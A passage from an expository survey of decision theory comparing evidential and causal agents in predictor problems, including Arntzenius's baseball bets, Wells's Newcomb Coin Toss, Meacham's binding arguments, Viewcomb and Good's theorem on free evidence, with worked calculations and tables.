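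A predictor who always speaks can therefore be perfect only if the agent's bet doesn't depend on what he says. Arntzenius's evidential and causal agents both meet this condition, since neither ever switches teams. But the condition restricts what an agent can believe about herself. If she is sure that the predictor is perfect and that her bets don't affect the games, she must also be sure that she won't respond to his messages in either of the last two ways. She can't be certain that a message is true while leaving open whether she will bet in a way that would make it false.

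### A causal agent who knows how she bets

Arntzenius's argument also requires causal agents to bet on the Yankees every time. His calculation for them uses the same 90% chance of a Yankees win before and after the message, but an agent can learn a lot about the game from the message if she has a view about which bet she will make. Someone who expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose should conclude that the Red Sox will probably win. In a note to *No Regrets*, Arntzenius says he assumes that his causal agent doesn't know she is a causal decision theorist and has no probabilities for her own bets.

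Wells drops this assumption and considers a reflective causal agent, Casey. Suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose.

1. Let p be her probability, after the message, that the Yankees will win. The Yankees bet is worth 3p − 2 to her and the Red Sox bet is worth 2 − 3p, so she prefers the Yankees bet only if p is above 2/3.
2. Since she will lose her bet, the Yankees win exactly when she bets on the Red Sox. If b is her probability of betting on the Yankees, then p = 1 − b.
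3. So she prefers the Yankees bet only if b is below 1/3.
4. But Casey believes that she will do whatever CDT recommends. If it recommended the Yankees, b would be high, which contradicts step 3.

She can't settle on the Red Sox either. She prefers the Red Sox bet only if b is above 1/3, and b would be low if she expected to make that bet. Wells compares her position to Death in Damascus. At b = 1/3, she values both bets at $0, even though a perfect predictor has just told her that she will lose either $1 or $2.

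If the predictor says "win", Casey can settle on either bet. The Yankees now win exactly when she bets on them, so p = b. If she is sure that she will back the Yankees, their bet is worth $1 and the other is worth −$1. If she is sure that she will back the Red Sox, that bet is worth $2 and the Yankees bet −$2. Arntzenius's own theory of deliberation selects the equilibrium with the highest utility, which here is betting on the Red Sox. So even after the more favourable message, Casey can't infer that she will bet on the Yankees just from knowing that she follows CDT.

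We can also work out which beliefs about her bet would make a causal agent behave as Arntzenius says. Let y be her probability, before the message, that she will bet on the Yankees, and suppose she regards her bet and the result of the game as independent at that point. She then expects to win her bet with probability 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y). After the message, her probability that the Yankees will win the game is

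0.9y / (0.1 + 0.8y) if the message is "win"

0.9(1 − y) / (0.9 − 0.8y) if the message is "lose"

CDT recommends betting on the Yankees when this probability is above 2/3. That requires y to be above 2/11 (about 18%) after "win" and below 9/11 (about 82%) after "lose".

| Self-prediction of a Yankees bet (y) | Probability that the Yankees win after "win" | Probability that the Yankees win after "lose" | CDT's bet after "win" | CDT's bet after "lose" |
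|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 99.9% | Red Sox | Yankees |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% | Red Sox | Yankees |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | Yankees | Yankees |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% | Yankees | Red Sox |
| 99% | 99.9% | 8.3% | Yankees | Red Sox |

The message leaves the 90% unchanged only when y is 50%, so having no view about her bet has the same effect as thinking that each bet is equally likely. For any y between 2/11 and 9/11, she bets on the Yankees after both messages. She therefore bets on them in every game, which makes the accurate value of y 100%, so the causal agent who gains 70 cents a game is badly wrong about what she will do. If she corrects her self-prediction to nearly 100%, CDT tells her to switch to the Red Sox whenever she hears "lose". No predictor could then always foresee how she responds to the messages.

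This also weakens Schwarz's use of the case against Ahmed, since Schwarz assumes that CDT always recommends betting on the Yankees. His point about reference populations doesn't depend on that assumption, because the case with two transparent boxes raises the same question about which agents faced the same choice, and there is no doubt there about what each agent would choose.

### Paying to silence the predictor

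Wells tries to rescue Arntzenius's argument by adding an earlier choice. Before the series starts, the agent may pay a small one-time fee to keep the predictor silent throughout.

Eva, the reflective evidential agent, pays to avoid hearing the messages. She knows that if she hears them, she will always bet on the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents a game. Without them, she will always bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents, so avoiding the messages is worth up to $1.40 a game to her.

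If Casey could expect to bet on the Yankees every time without paying the fee, she would keep her money and end up richer than Eva. This comparison wouldn't mix two points of view, because both agents would judge their prospects before receiving any message. But Casey can't expect this of herself, for the reason Wells gives in his proof. So she too pays the fee, bets on the Yankees in every game, and ends up no better off than Eva.

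Could a less self-aware causal agent avoid the fee? Suppose again that she treats her bet and the result as independent before the message. If she declines, she expects to average

0.7y − 0.7(1 − y) = 1.4y − 0.7

dollars a game. Paying gives her 70 cents a game minus the fee, so she declines only if the fee is more than 1.4(1 − y) dollars for each game in the series. But to back the Yankees after both messages, she also needs y to be below 9/11. She can meet both conditions only if the fee is more than about 25 cents a game. A small fee spread over a long series costs much less than that. To save the fee and still collect the 70 cents, she would have to be almost sure of betting on the Yankees when she turned down the silence, and then much less sure once the games began.

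According to Wells, the argument fails because CDT's advice after "lose" depends on which bet the agent thinks she will make. He therefore proposes Newcomb Coin Toss, a problem in which CDT is meant to give the same advice whatever the agent believes about her own choice.

### Knowing the result in advance

The predictor in Arntzenius's case gives the agent information about the future. Gallow argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that decisions of this kind raise no new problems for CDT. He says someone has foreknowledge when future events have caused her to know something about the future. For example, an oracle might see what will happen and tell her.

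In Gallow's simplest betting case, a fair coin is about to be flipped. A $50 bet pays out $150 if the coin lands heads, but the oracle has said that it will land tails. If CDT valued the bet using the coin's 50% chance of heads, it would be worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25, and CDT would recommend a bet the agent knows she will lose. Gallow replies that when we ask what would happen if she bet, we should hold fixed everything that doesn't causally depend on her betting, including how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50. Similarly, if Arntzenius's predictor said "the Red Sox will win", EDT and CDT would both recommend betting on the Red Sox.

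But the predictor talks about her bet, not about the game. Gallow gives a closer parallel with two gifts, one for the agent and one for her sister, where one gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle says that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own gift. CDT is indifferent, because the sticker doesn't change what Santa has already put in each box. Gallow defends this verdict by imagining that the sister makes the decision while the agent can see inside both gifts. If the sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, the agent would see that she was wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy.

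Gallow cites an argument that putting the sticker on one's own gift really does cause Santa to have given one the toy. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) consider the similar possibility that declining the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem causes the predictor to have put the million in the box. CDT would then recommend one-boxing too, and they argue that this possibility leads to a dilemma for causalists. Similarly, if an agent in Arntzenius's case who was told that she will win thought her bet could make her team win, the causal values of the bets would be $1 and $2, the same as the evidential values, and she would back the Red Sox.

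Gallow assumes that the sticker has no such effect. The bets still differ from the sticker, because which team the agent backs does affect what she gets. Another of his cases shares this feature. A black coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and a white coin lands tails two-thirds of the time. If the agent flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white one, nothing is at stake. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. If c is her probability of flipping the black coin, Gallow calculates

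U(black) = 30 − 120c

U(white) = 0

CDT tells her to flip the white coin if c is above 25% and the black coin if it is below. She knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but not that it would have landed tails whichever coin she flipped. If she flips the white coin, the oracle was talking about that coin, and flipping the black one would have been a good bet, worth $30 on average. Gallow therefore warns against concluding that she should obviously avoid the bet because the coin will land tails anyway.

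The same goes for a bettor who hears "lose". She knows that she will lose, but not that she would lose whichever way she bet, since one of the two bets is going to win. If she backs the Yankees, she loses $2 when the other bet would have won $2. If she backs the Red Sox, she loses $1 when the other bet would have won $1. On Gallow's view, CDT is right that whichever bet she makes, the other would have been better. He does see a problem in CDT's advice changing with her self-prediction, since an act shouldn't stop being permissible just because she is going to perform it. But he thinks Death in Damascus already raised that problem without any foreknowledge.

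His dialogue offers a way to avoid it, since Chloe's rule about wealth created doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act. Applied to Arntzenius's bets, the rule gives these losses:

| Message | Loss from betting on the Yankees | Loss from betting on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "Win" | −$2 | −$4 |
| "Lose" | $4 | $2 |

The Red Sox bet has the lower loss after either message, so someone who follows Chloe's rule bets on the Red Sox in every game and loses 70 cents on average, as an evidential agent does.

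A theory that Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016 has the same result. Gallow says it agrees with CDT except when the agent has foreknowledge. An agent who follows Hitchcock's theory first supposes that she performs an act, and only then takes the oracle's message into account. If the message is that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If the message is that she will lose, the Red Sox bet is worth −$1 and the Yankees bet −$2. She too bets on the Red Sox every time, although both theories recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

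## Comparing agents who must predict a later choice: Newcomb Coin Toss

Newcomb Coin Toss adds a predictor and a light to the previous section's Coin Toss game. Wells designed it so that, unlike in Arntzenius's baseball case, CDT's advice about the last choice wouldn't depend on the agent's self-prediction. He also wanted evidential and causal agents to get good opportunities equally often, so that neither could blame their losses on worse opportunities.

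### The box, the forecast and the light

The events come in this order.

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin. On heads he puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box, and on tails he puts in an invoice for $4,000.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he forecast that she would take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he forecast that she would buy it. In the other two cases he tosses another fair coin, and turns the light on if it lands heads and off if it lands tails.
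4. The agent either looks at the light or pays a fee of $2,000 to make her next choice without looking.
5. She buys the box or takes it for free, and gets whatever is in it.

Buying the box gets her nothing that she couldn't have had for free, and the fee gets her nothing except not seeing the light. The first coin settles the contents before the predictor makes his forecast, and nothing the agent does can change them. As in Coin Toss, the contents are worth $1,000 on average, whoever opens the box. An agent's average return in dollars is

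1,000 − 3,000 × (share of rounds in which she buys) − 2,000 × (share of rounds in which she pays the fee)

So to find out how rich she ends up, we only need to know what she does.

### Why an evidential agent buys the box

Suppose first that the predictor is perfect and the agent has seen that the light is on. If she buys the box, he forecast that she would, and with that forecast the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque. So buying is conclusive evidence that she will gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, he forecast that instead. With that forecast, the light always comes on if the box holds the cheque and comes on half the time if it holds the invoice, so she has only a two-thirds chance of the cheque.

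If the light is off, taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that it holds the invoice, while buying it leaves a one-third chance that it holds the cheque. Whatever she sees, the cheque is more likely to be in the box if she buys it than if she takes it for free.

Wells assumes in his calculations that the predictor is 99% reliable about each act. In 4,000 rounds in which agents buy the box and 4,000 in which they take it for free, the predictor would on average be right 3,960 times and wrong 40 times in each group.

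| | Rounds with the light on | Of these, with the cheque | Rounds with the light off | Of these, with the cheque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1,020 | 1,010 (99%) | 2,980 | 990 (33%) |
| Take for free | 2,980 | 1,990 (67%) | 1,020 | 10 (1%) |

With the rounded percentages, the evidential values after the light comes on are

V(buy) = 0.99 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $7,000 = $2,900

V(free) = 0.67 × $6,000 − 0.33 × $4,000 = $2,700

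and if the light is off they are

V(buy) = 0.33 × $3,000 − 0.67 × $7,000 = −$3,700

V(free) = 0.01 × $6,000 − 0.99 × $4,000 = −$3,900

So EDT advises her to buy the box in both cases. (The lead is about $224 without the rounding.)

Before she sees the light, EDT instead recommends taking the box for free, since V(buy) is −$2,000 and V(free) is $1,000. Neither act is evidence about how a fair coin landed, so half of those who buy the box and half of those who take it for free find the cheque.

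Both sets of figures are right, and the table shows the same kind of reversal as the Red Sox bets. Whether the light is on or off, buyers do about $224 better than people who take the box for free and see the same light. But everyone does worse when the light is off, and buyers see it off in roughly three rounds out of four, while people who take the box for free see it on that often. Over all rounds, buyers end up $3,000 worse off, exactly the price they pay.

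### Why a causal agent doesn't

The causal agent has seen the light, and it tells her something about the contents. Let x be her probability for the cheque after seeing it. Then

U(buy) = 10,000x − 7,000

U(free) = 10,000x − 4,000

Taking the box for free is worth $3,000 more than buying it at every value of x. Her prediction of her own choice affects x. If the light is on, x is 67% when she is sure she will take the box for free and 99% when she is sure she will buy it. But a higher x raises the value of both options equally, as in Newcomb's problem. She can therefore follow CDT and know that she is about to do so without undermining its advice. Casey could not do this after she heard "lose" in the baseball case.

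### Looking at the light or paying the fee

Eva, the reflective evidential agent, has to decide whether to look. She can work out that she will buy the box if she does, whatever the light shows. If she pays the fee, she learns nothing new between the two choices, so she will still prefer to take the box for free and will do that. Her evidential values are

V(look) = −$2,000

V(pay) = $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000

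So she pays. She would pay any fee below $3,000, since that is what she expects to waste if she looks.

Casey, the reflective causal agent, knows that she will take the box for free either way. Looking is worth $1,000 to her and paying is worth −$1,000, so she looks.

After paying the fee, Eva is $4,000 ahead in months when the box holds the cheque and $6,000 behind in months when it holds the invoice, so over many months she loses $1,000 a month on average. Casey pays no fee, so she makes $6,000 from each cheque and loses only $4,000 on each invoice, which leaves her $1,000 a month better off on average. Wells bases a new argument from wealth on this difference. Reflective causal agents are richer on average than reflective evidential agents in this problem, and he thinks the best explanation is that CDT's advice is rational and EDT's isn't. Lewis had looked for a case that could be used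 against one-boxers in this way and concluded that there was none. Wells says this case lets causalists ask evidentialists why they end up poorer when the problem is fair.

Eva cannot excuse her expected losses as causalists do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the other side had better opportunities, because half of her boxes hold the cheque, as do half of Casey's. She also cannot use Ahmed and Price's objection to Arntzenius, that he combined advice given after a message with an average expected before it. Eva makes her forecast before she sees any light, and at that point she expects to lose money and expects Casey to make money.

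Eva loses her money in an odd way, though. EDT and CDT disagree about whether to buy the box after seeing the light, but Eva never buys it. She pays the fee and takes the box for free. Both theories recommend paying the fee to anyone who is sure they would buy the box after looking. Eva therefore spends $2,000 to avoid a purchase that EDT would have recommended, and she has to predict that recommendation correctly to know that the purchase is worth avoiding.

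### When an agent is wrong about her later choice

Wells considers only agents who predict themselves accurately. The results below for agents who mispredict themselves are not his, but they follow by arithmetic from his payoffs. In each column, the agent is nearly certain before the first choice of what she would do if she looked.

| | Expects to take the box for free after looking | Expects to buy the box after looking |
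|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | Mistaken: looks, then buys. Average −$2,000 | Accurate: pays, then takes it for free. Average −$1,000 |
| Causal agent | Accurate: looks, then takes it for free. Average $1,000 | Mistaken: pays, then takes it for free. Average −$1,000 |

An evidential agent could easily make the mistake in the first column. Before she looks, she prefers taking the box for free, and she may assume that she will still prefer it afterwards. So she doesn't pay the fee, sees the light, finds that buying now looks better, and spends $3,000.

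A causal agent is less likely to make the opposite mistake, but she could be wrong about which theory she will follow. Weatherson points out that she would also pay if she thought she would become an evidential agent before the second choice. If she doesn't become one, she has wasted $2,000.

Both agents make the same first choice within each column, because their theories agree about the fee once the later act is settled. If both expect to buy, both pay the fee and end up with the same amount of money. If both expect to take the box for free, both look, and the evidential agent ends up with $3,000 less. The $2,000 gap in the argument from wealth is between two agents who have opposite but correct beliefs about their own later choices. Some mistakes in those beliefs would close the gap and others would widen it, but no pairing of these agents puts the evidential one ahead.

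### Whose choices the predictor has to foresee

The 99% figure needs more careful interpretation than in Newcomb's problem, because agents now make two choices and the predictor forecasts only the second. Wells gives one reliability for both buying the box and taking it for free, but he does not say whether it holds separately among people who looked at the light and people who paid not to.

Half of those who paid find the cheque however good the predictor is, because they never see the light and the forecast doesn't affect what is in the box.

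EDT's advice to those who looked depends on it. Wells's calculation updates Eva's probabilities on the light being on, but not on her having looked at it. If evidential agents behave as he says, nearly everyone who looks goes on to buy, and nearly everyone who takes the box for free has paid the fee. A good record with people who take it for free would then come almost entirely from people who never saw the light. That record might give Eva very little evidence about what the predictor would have forecast if she had looked and then taken the box for free.

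Suppose a predictor can foresee only the first choice, so he forecasts "buy" for everyone who will look and "free" for everyone who will pay. He is right about both acts as long as agents behave like Eva. But once Eva has looked, she should be sure that he forecast "buy", whatever she does next. If the light is on, the box certainly holds the cheque, and taking it for free is worth $6,000 instead of $3,000. If the light is off, the probability that the box holds the cheque is one third whether or not she buys, so buying still leaves her $3,000 worse off. With this predictor, EDT agrees with CDT that she should take the box for free. A reflective evidential agent would foresee this, look at the light and take the box for free, so the predictor would be wrong about her every time.

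So the problem has to stipulate that among people who have looked, the predictor foresees each of the two acts 99% of the time. This is a natural reading of the story, and with it the result stands. The required accuracy is high, however. If a is the predictor's accuracy about each act among people who look, then after either light

V(buy) − V(free) = 10,000 × (2a − 1)/(3 + 4a − 4a²) − 3,000

| Accuracy among people who look (a) | V(buy) − V(free) | EDT's advice after looking | Average of a reflective evidential agent |
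|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$3,000 | Take for free | $1,000 |
| 90% | −$619 | Take for free | $1,000 |
| 97% | $16 | Buy | −$1,000 |
| 99% | $224 | Buy | −$1,000 |
| 100% | $333 | Buy | −$1,000 |

The advice changes when the predictor's accuracy is about 96.8%. With the 90% predictor of the earlier sections, Eva and Casey would make the same choices and end up equally rich. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the theories lead to different choices at any accuracy above 50.05%.

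To avoid dividing by zero, Eva must either have a little doubt that she will buy the box after looking or use conditional probabilities that aren't defined as ratios.

Her choice also mustn't depend on the light. Suppose someone buys the box only if the light is on. The light comes on a quarter of the time if the predictor forecasts "buy" and three quarters of the time if he forecasts "free", assuming his forecast doesn't depend on the contents. Either way, he is right in only one round in four. If someone buys only when the light is off, he is right in three rounds out of four, which is still well below 99%. Eva and Casey both meet this condition, since Eva would buy whether the light is on or off and Casey wouldn't buy in either case.

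### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, defends EDT by denying that Wells has presented a decision problem in which evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents despite having the same opportunities. He holds that Wells's example can yield four different problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in all four, though the evidential agents typically have better opportunities. He also claims that in another case causal agents end up worse off than evidential agents despite having the same opportunities.

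Something like the second claim holds if we take the choices in the example one at a time, which may be surprising given the figures of −$1,000 and $1,000. The division below comes from the payoffs, not from Ahmed.

| Choice | Evidential agents | Causal agents | Chance of the cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box, with the light on | Buy, average $2,900 | Take for free, average $2,700 | 99% against 67% |
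| The box, with the light off | Buy, average −$3,700 | Take for free, average −$3,900 | 33% against 1% |
| The box, after paying the fee | Take for free | Take for free | 50% each |
| The fee, for agents who will make the same later choice and know it | Same choice | Same choice | 50% each |

Wherever the theories give different advice, evidential agents do better, but they also find the cheque more often. A causalist will therefore object, as in Newcomb's problem, that the evidential agents had better opportunities. Where the opportunities are equal, the agents do the same thing. The evidential agents do worse only when we compare results over the two choices together.

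According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects to comparing Eva and Casey because they aren't in equivalent situations at the first stage. Eva knows that she will use EDT later, while Casey knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about something that bears on the fee.

Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can afford this complaint. The original argument from wealth is supposed to work against CDT in Newcomb's problem, where the two agents also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the argument fails in the very case it was made for. (He also offers a signalling game in which, he says, the agents' beliefs don't differ in this way.)

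If Eva and Casey exchanged their self-predictions, neither would choose differently in Newcomb's problem, but in Newcomb Coin Toss Eva would look and Casey would pay. Ahmed could therefore object to differences in belief that change the agents' choices and accept those that don't.

But it is hard to see Eva's belief as bad luck in her evidence, because she knows that she will follow EDT and so buy the box. If she had Casey's belief instead, it would be false, and she would lose another $1,000 a month. A defender of EDT can say that each of Eva's choices is right given what she knows at the time. But the defender still has to explain why a rational agent should need protection from her own next choice when she expects to remain rational, forget nothing and want the same things.

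Causal agents can get into similar trouble, which makes Ahmed's third claim easier to believe. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, where Death's appointment book works as before. He is thirsty and tired, needs an hour to reach either city, and has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. On CDT, he goes back and forth until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer city.

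One might object that if a man foresees turning round, a step towards Aleppo gives him no reason to become more confident of reaching it. Meacham avoids this objection by adding a chance, after every step, that the man involuntarily takes another step in a random direction. A step towards Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there.

An evidential man in the same position regards the cities as equally dangerous. Once he is a step closer to one of them, he keeps going because the walk is shorter. If the book is 90% reliable about everyone, both men have a one in ten chance of escaping Death, and the evidential man's only advantage is four more hours at a tavern. The causal man can know all this in advance and still dither. His problem differs from Eva's because he dithers as CDT's advice changes with his self-prediction, whereas she knows exactly what EDT will advise.

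### Binding

Both of them would do better if they could bind themselves, that is, fix their later choices in advance so that the whole sequence becomes a single option. The man would pick a city and commit himself to walking there. Eva could choose among these sequences:

| Sequence | Average return |
|---|---|
| Look, then take the box for free | $1,000 |
| Pay, then take the box for free | −$1,000 |
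| Look, then buy the box | −$2,000 |
| Pay, then buy the box | −$4,000 |

She could also commit to buying the box after only one of the lights, but that would just lose her $3,000 in some rounds. Before she looks, her evidential values match these averages, so she would choose the first sequence, as Casey does, and earn as much. An evidentialist can therefore object that EDT's followers lose money in Newcomb Coin Toss only if they can't commit in advance.

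Wells replies that this describes a different problem, one in which an agent writes both decisions on a card, hands it to a proxy and watches from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. In his own problem, the agent must make the second choice herself, and she has strong evidence that she will then do whatever she considers rational. He adopts the philosopher John Pollock's condition that something is an option for an agent only if she is certain that she will do it if she tries. Eva doubts that she would take the box for free after looking, even if she now resolved to, so that sequence isn't one of her options. Wells adds that the proxy version need not supply another argument against EDT, because one is enough.

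The evidentialist can then say that Eva's trouble comes from her situation, not her theory. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way about different cases in 2004. Meacham formulates their view as the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it.

Their best example is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece can't change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off accepting it. The same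 reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her at 0. If she could, she would commit herself to accepting some large but finite number of pieces. If she regards each decision as independent of the others, EDT and CDT both lead her to this loss, so the problem may seem to be her inability to commit herself.

The Binding Principle would help EDT more than CDT in arguments from wealth. As Meacham points out, an evidential agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictor in Arntzenius's baseball case would commit to backing the Yankees, so her losses there would no longer count against EDT. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent couldn't affect it even by binding herself. She would two-box and stay poor, and her loss would still count against CDT.

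Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem. If Eve would do fine when able to commit herself, that doesn't improve the advice she gets in a situation where she can't. The ability to bind oneself is useful, but so is omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. He makes the same argument against defending CDT in Death in Damascus on the grounds that the man would be fine if he had an unpredictable coin.

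Wells agrees. He also finds it implausible that Eva's inability to bind herself explains why she does worse than Casey, since Casey can't bind herself either.

A shared limitation can be part of such an explanation, though. If two people can't swim and only one falls in the river, her inability to swim helps explain why only she drowned, but a full explanation must also mention that only she fell in. Similarly, Eva's preference about the box reverses when she sees the light, while Casey's stays the same, and that reversal comes from EDT. An evidentialist may still think the reversal is a reasonable response to new evidence, but her explanation has to include it as well as the lack of binding.

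Both philosophers accept a weaker principle, which Meacham calls "Ought entails Can (Binding)". Under this principle, failing to avoid a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if no rule could avoid that result without binding. The principle doesn't help EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, since CDT avoids the loss without binding.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

It doesn't excuse either theory in the case of Satan's apple, because Meacham constructs a rule that avoids that disaster without any binding. He calls it committal decision theory. It tells an agent to do what she would originally have wanted to bind herself to do. Call a full specification of what to do in every decision problem a comprehensive strategy, S. Its value is

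Σ ic(w : S) iu(w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility of w according to her initial desires, and ic(w : S) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she acts on S. Reading that supposition evidentially or causally gives an evidential or a causal version of the theory. At each choice she does what the best strategy says. She may take account of what she has learned since, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs, but she goes on comparing strategies by her initial probabilities.

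An agent who followed the evidential version would look at the light and then take the box for free, because that strategy is best from her standpoint before looking. She would average $1,000, like Casey. In Newcomb's problem she would one-box and average $900,000. So even if Newcomb Coin Toss refutes standard EDT, it doesn't refute one-boxing. Someone who judged theories only by how rich their followers become in these two problems would choose neither EDT nor CDT.

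The standard theories can themselves favour this kind of rule. Following Skyrms, Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if, by its own standard, following it is among the best ways to act. He doesn't expect a rule to be self-recommending when an agent thinks that she will forget something, that her desires will change, or that she may not stick to the rule. Eva expects none of these, yet EDT would advise her to make sure that she followed CDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, if she could. Wells regards this as a separate worry about EDT. He thinks such failures are less surprising in problems with infinitely many choices, like Satan's apple, but Eva makes only two. The worry applies to CDT as well, since the man in the desert has finitely many steps to take, and CDT would advise him to make sure that he stopped following it at every step.

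Committal decision theory has problems of its own, as Meacham admits. Its evidential version recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem even when both are transparent. Its recommendation is also strange in the case of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home. The committal theory recommends going, because it evaluates each strategy on the supposition that she sticks to it, and the best strategy is to go and not drink. A reflective agent who follows the theory at every stage will stick to her strategy, but the alcoholic correctly expects that she won't.

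## Other two-stage comparisons: looking in the box and signalling to a predictor

In Newcomb Coin Toss, the evidential agent pays to avoid some evidence and ends up poorer than the causal agent. In a simpler problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, she also pays to avoid evidence but ends up much richer than the causal agent.

### Looking in the box

Viewcomb is Newcomb's problem with an extra choice at the start. The agent may either look inside the opaque box for free before she one-boxes or two-boxes, or pay a fee to decide without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will one-box or two-box.

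Once she has looked, EDT and CDT agree that she should take both boxes, just as they do when both are transparent. A reflective evidential agent therefore knows that she will two-box if she looks, and that she will one-box if she doesn't. With a 90% predictor,

V(look) = V(two-box) = $101,000

V(pay) = V(one-box) − fee = $900,000 − fee

So she will pay up to $799,000 to stay ignorant. A causal agent two-boxes either way, so she won't pay anything.

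Suppose an evidential agent wrongly expects to one-box after looking. Looking seems to be worth $900,000 to her, so she doesn't pay to avoid it. Then she sees what is in the box and takes both boxes.

| Agent | What she expects to do after looking | What she does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, accurate | Two-box | Pays, then one-boxes | $900,000 minus the fee |
| Evidential, mistaken | One-box | Looks, then two-boxes | $101,000 |
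| Causal, accurate | Two-box | Looks, then two-boxes | $101,000 |

The evidential agent who is right about herself is the richest of the three if the fee is below $799,000. Paying the fee in Viewcomb lets her make a choice that goes with a full box nine times out of ten, whereas in Newcomb Coin Toss it only saved her from a bad purchase.

Causalists will explain her wealth as they do in Newcomb's problem: she had better opportunities. Wells supports this explanation with the example of an "insane theorist", who looks in the box and one-boxes anyway, leaving behind $1,000 that she knows she could have. This theorist averages $900,000 and pays no fee, so she is richer than any of the agents in the table, but nobody thinks she chooses well.

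This example is slightly awkward for Wells. The insane theorist and the accurate evidential agent find the million equally often, so by his standard of equal opportunity it seems fair to compare them, and the insane theorist ends up richer. Wells notices this and replies that average wealth is no evidence of rationality if the problem puts any choice at a disadvantage, as Viewcomb does with two-boxing. Requiring that no choice be at a disadvantage is stricter than requiring equal opportunity for the two groups being compared.

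### Good's theorem on free evidence

Paying to avoid evidence conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent who maximizes expected utility never lowers her expected utility by making a free observation before she chooses. The observation must have no cost of any kind, including lost time, and it must not affect anything that the success of her acts depends on.

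Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximize total income can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, because each state gets a regime at least as good for it as the national one. Possible observations correspond to states, and acts to tax regimes. If E stands for what the agent might observe, then

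Σ P(E) max EU(A|E) ≥ max Σ P(E) EU(A|E)

where each sum runs over the possible observations and each maximum over the acts. On the left she chooses the best act for each observation, and on the right she chooses one act without looking.

The inequality fails for an evidential agent in Viewcomb because it uses the same probabilities P(E) on both sides. For EDT, according to the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, this requires each observation to be as likely given that she looks as it is given that she performs any of the acts without looking. But the box is empty with probability 10% if she one-boxes without looking and 90% if she looks.

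Suppose she is 99% sure that she will pay and then one-box. Her plain probability for the million is 89.2%, so the left-hand side values looking at

0.892 × $1,001,000 + 0.108 × $1,000 = $893,000

Her evidential value for looking is only $101,000.

A causalist can say that Good was right to use the same probabilities on both sides, since looking doesn't change what is in the box. But CDT can also recommend refusing free evidence. In one of the post's examples, an agent can check whether it is raining before choosing between a black box and a white one. If a reliable predictor expected her to check, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. She thinks it is 50% likely that he expected her to check.

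If she doesn't check, she will take the white box, which she currently values at $1. If she does, she will conclude that he expected her to check and take the black box, which she currently values at only 50 cents. CDT therefore tells her not to check. The weather is irrelevant to this advice, which depends on what she would infer from her own act of checking. It also depends on her self-prediction, since it reverses if she is more than two-thirds sure that he expected her to check.

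Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample that doesn't involve a predictor. A clock with no markings has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and an agent who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one step. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the hand is at an odd number, or 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is at an even number. If the hand is at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. She then thinks an odd number is two-thirds likely, so she bets on odd and loses. The same happens at every position, so she is better off not looking. The example requires that she can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence she has, which some philosophers deny.

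Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with the weaker principle that an agent should make her act depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so for free. Doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as one way of doing this. In Viewcomb, an evidential agent could follow the principle if a machine looked in the box for her and carried out her instructions, since she could tell it to one-box in either case. If she looks in the box herself, she no longer has that option, because she will two-box.

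So if an agent refuses free evidence, that isn't enough to show that her decision theory is wrong. It also matters why she refuses. In Viewcomb she refuses because the evidence would reverse her preference between the boxes, and Arntzenius objects to that reversal directly.

### Weak Desire Reflection

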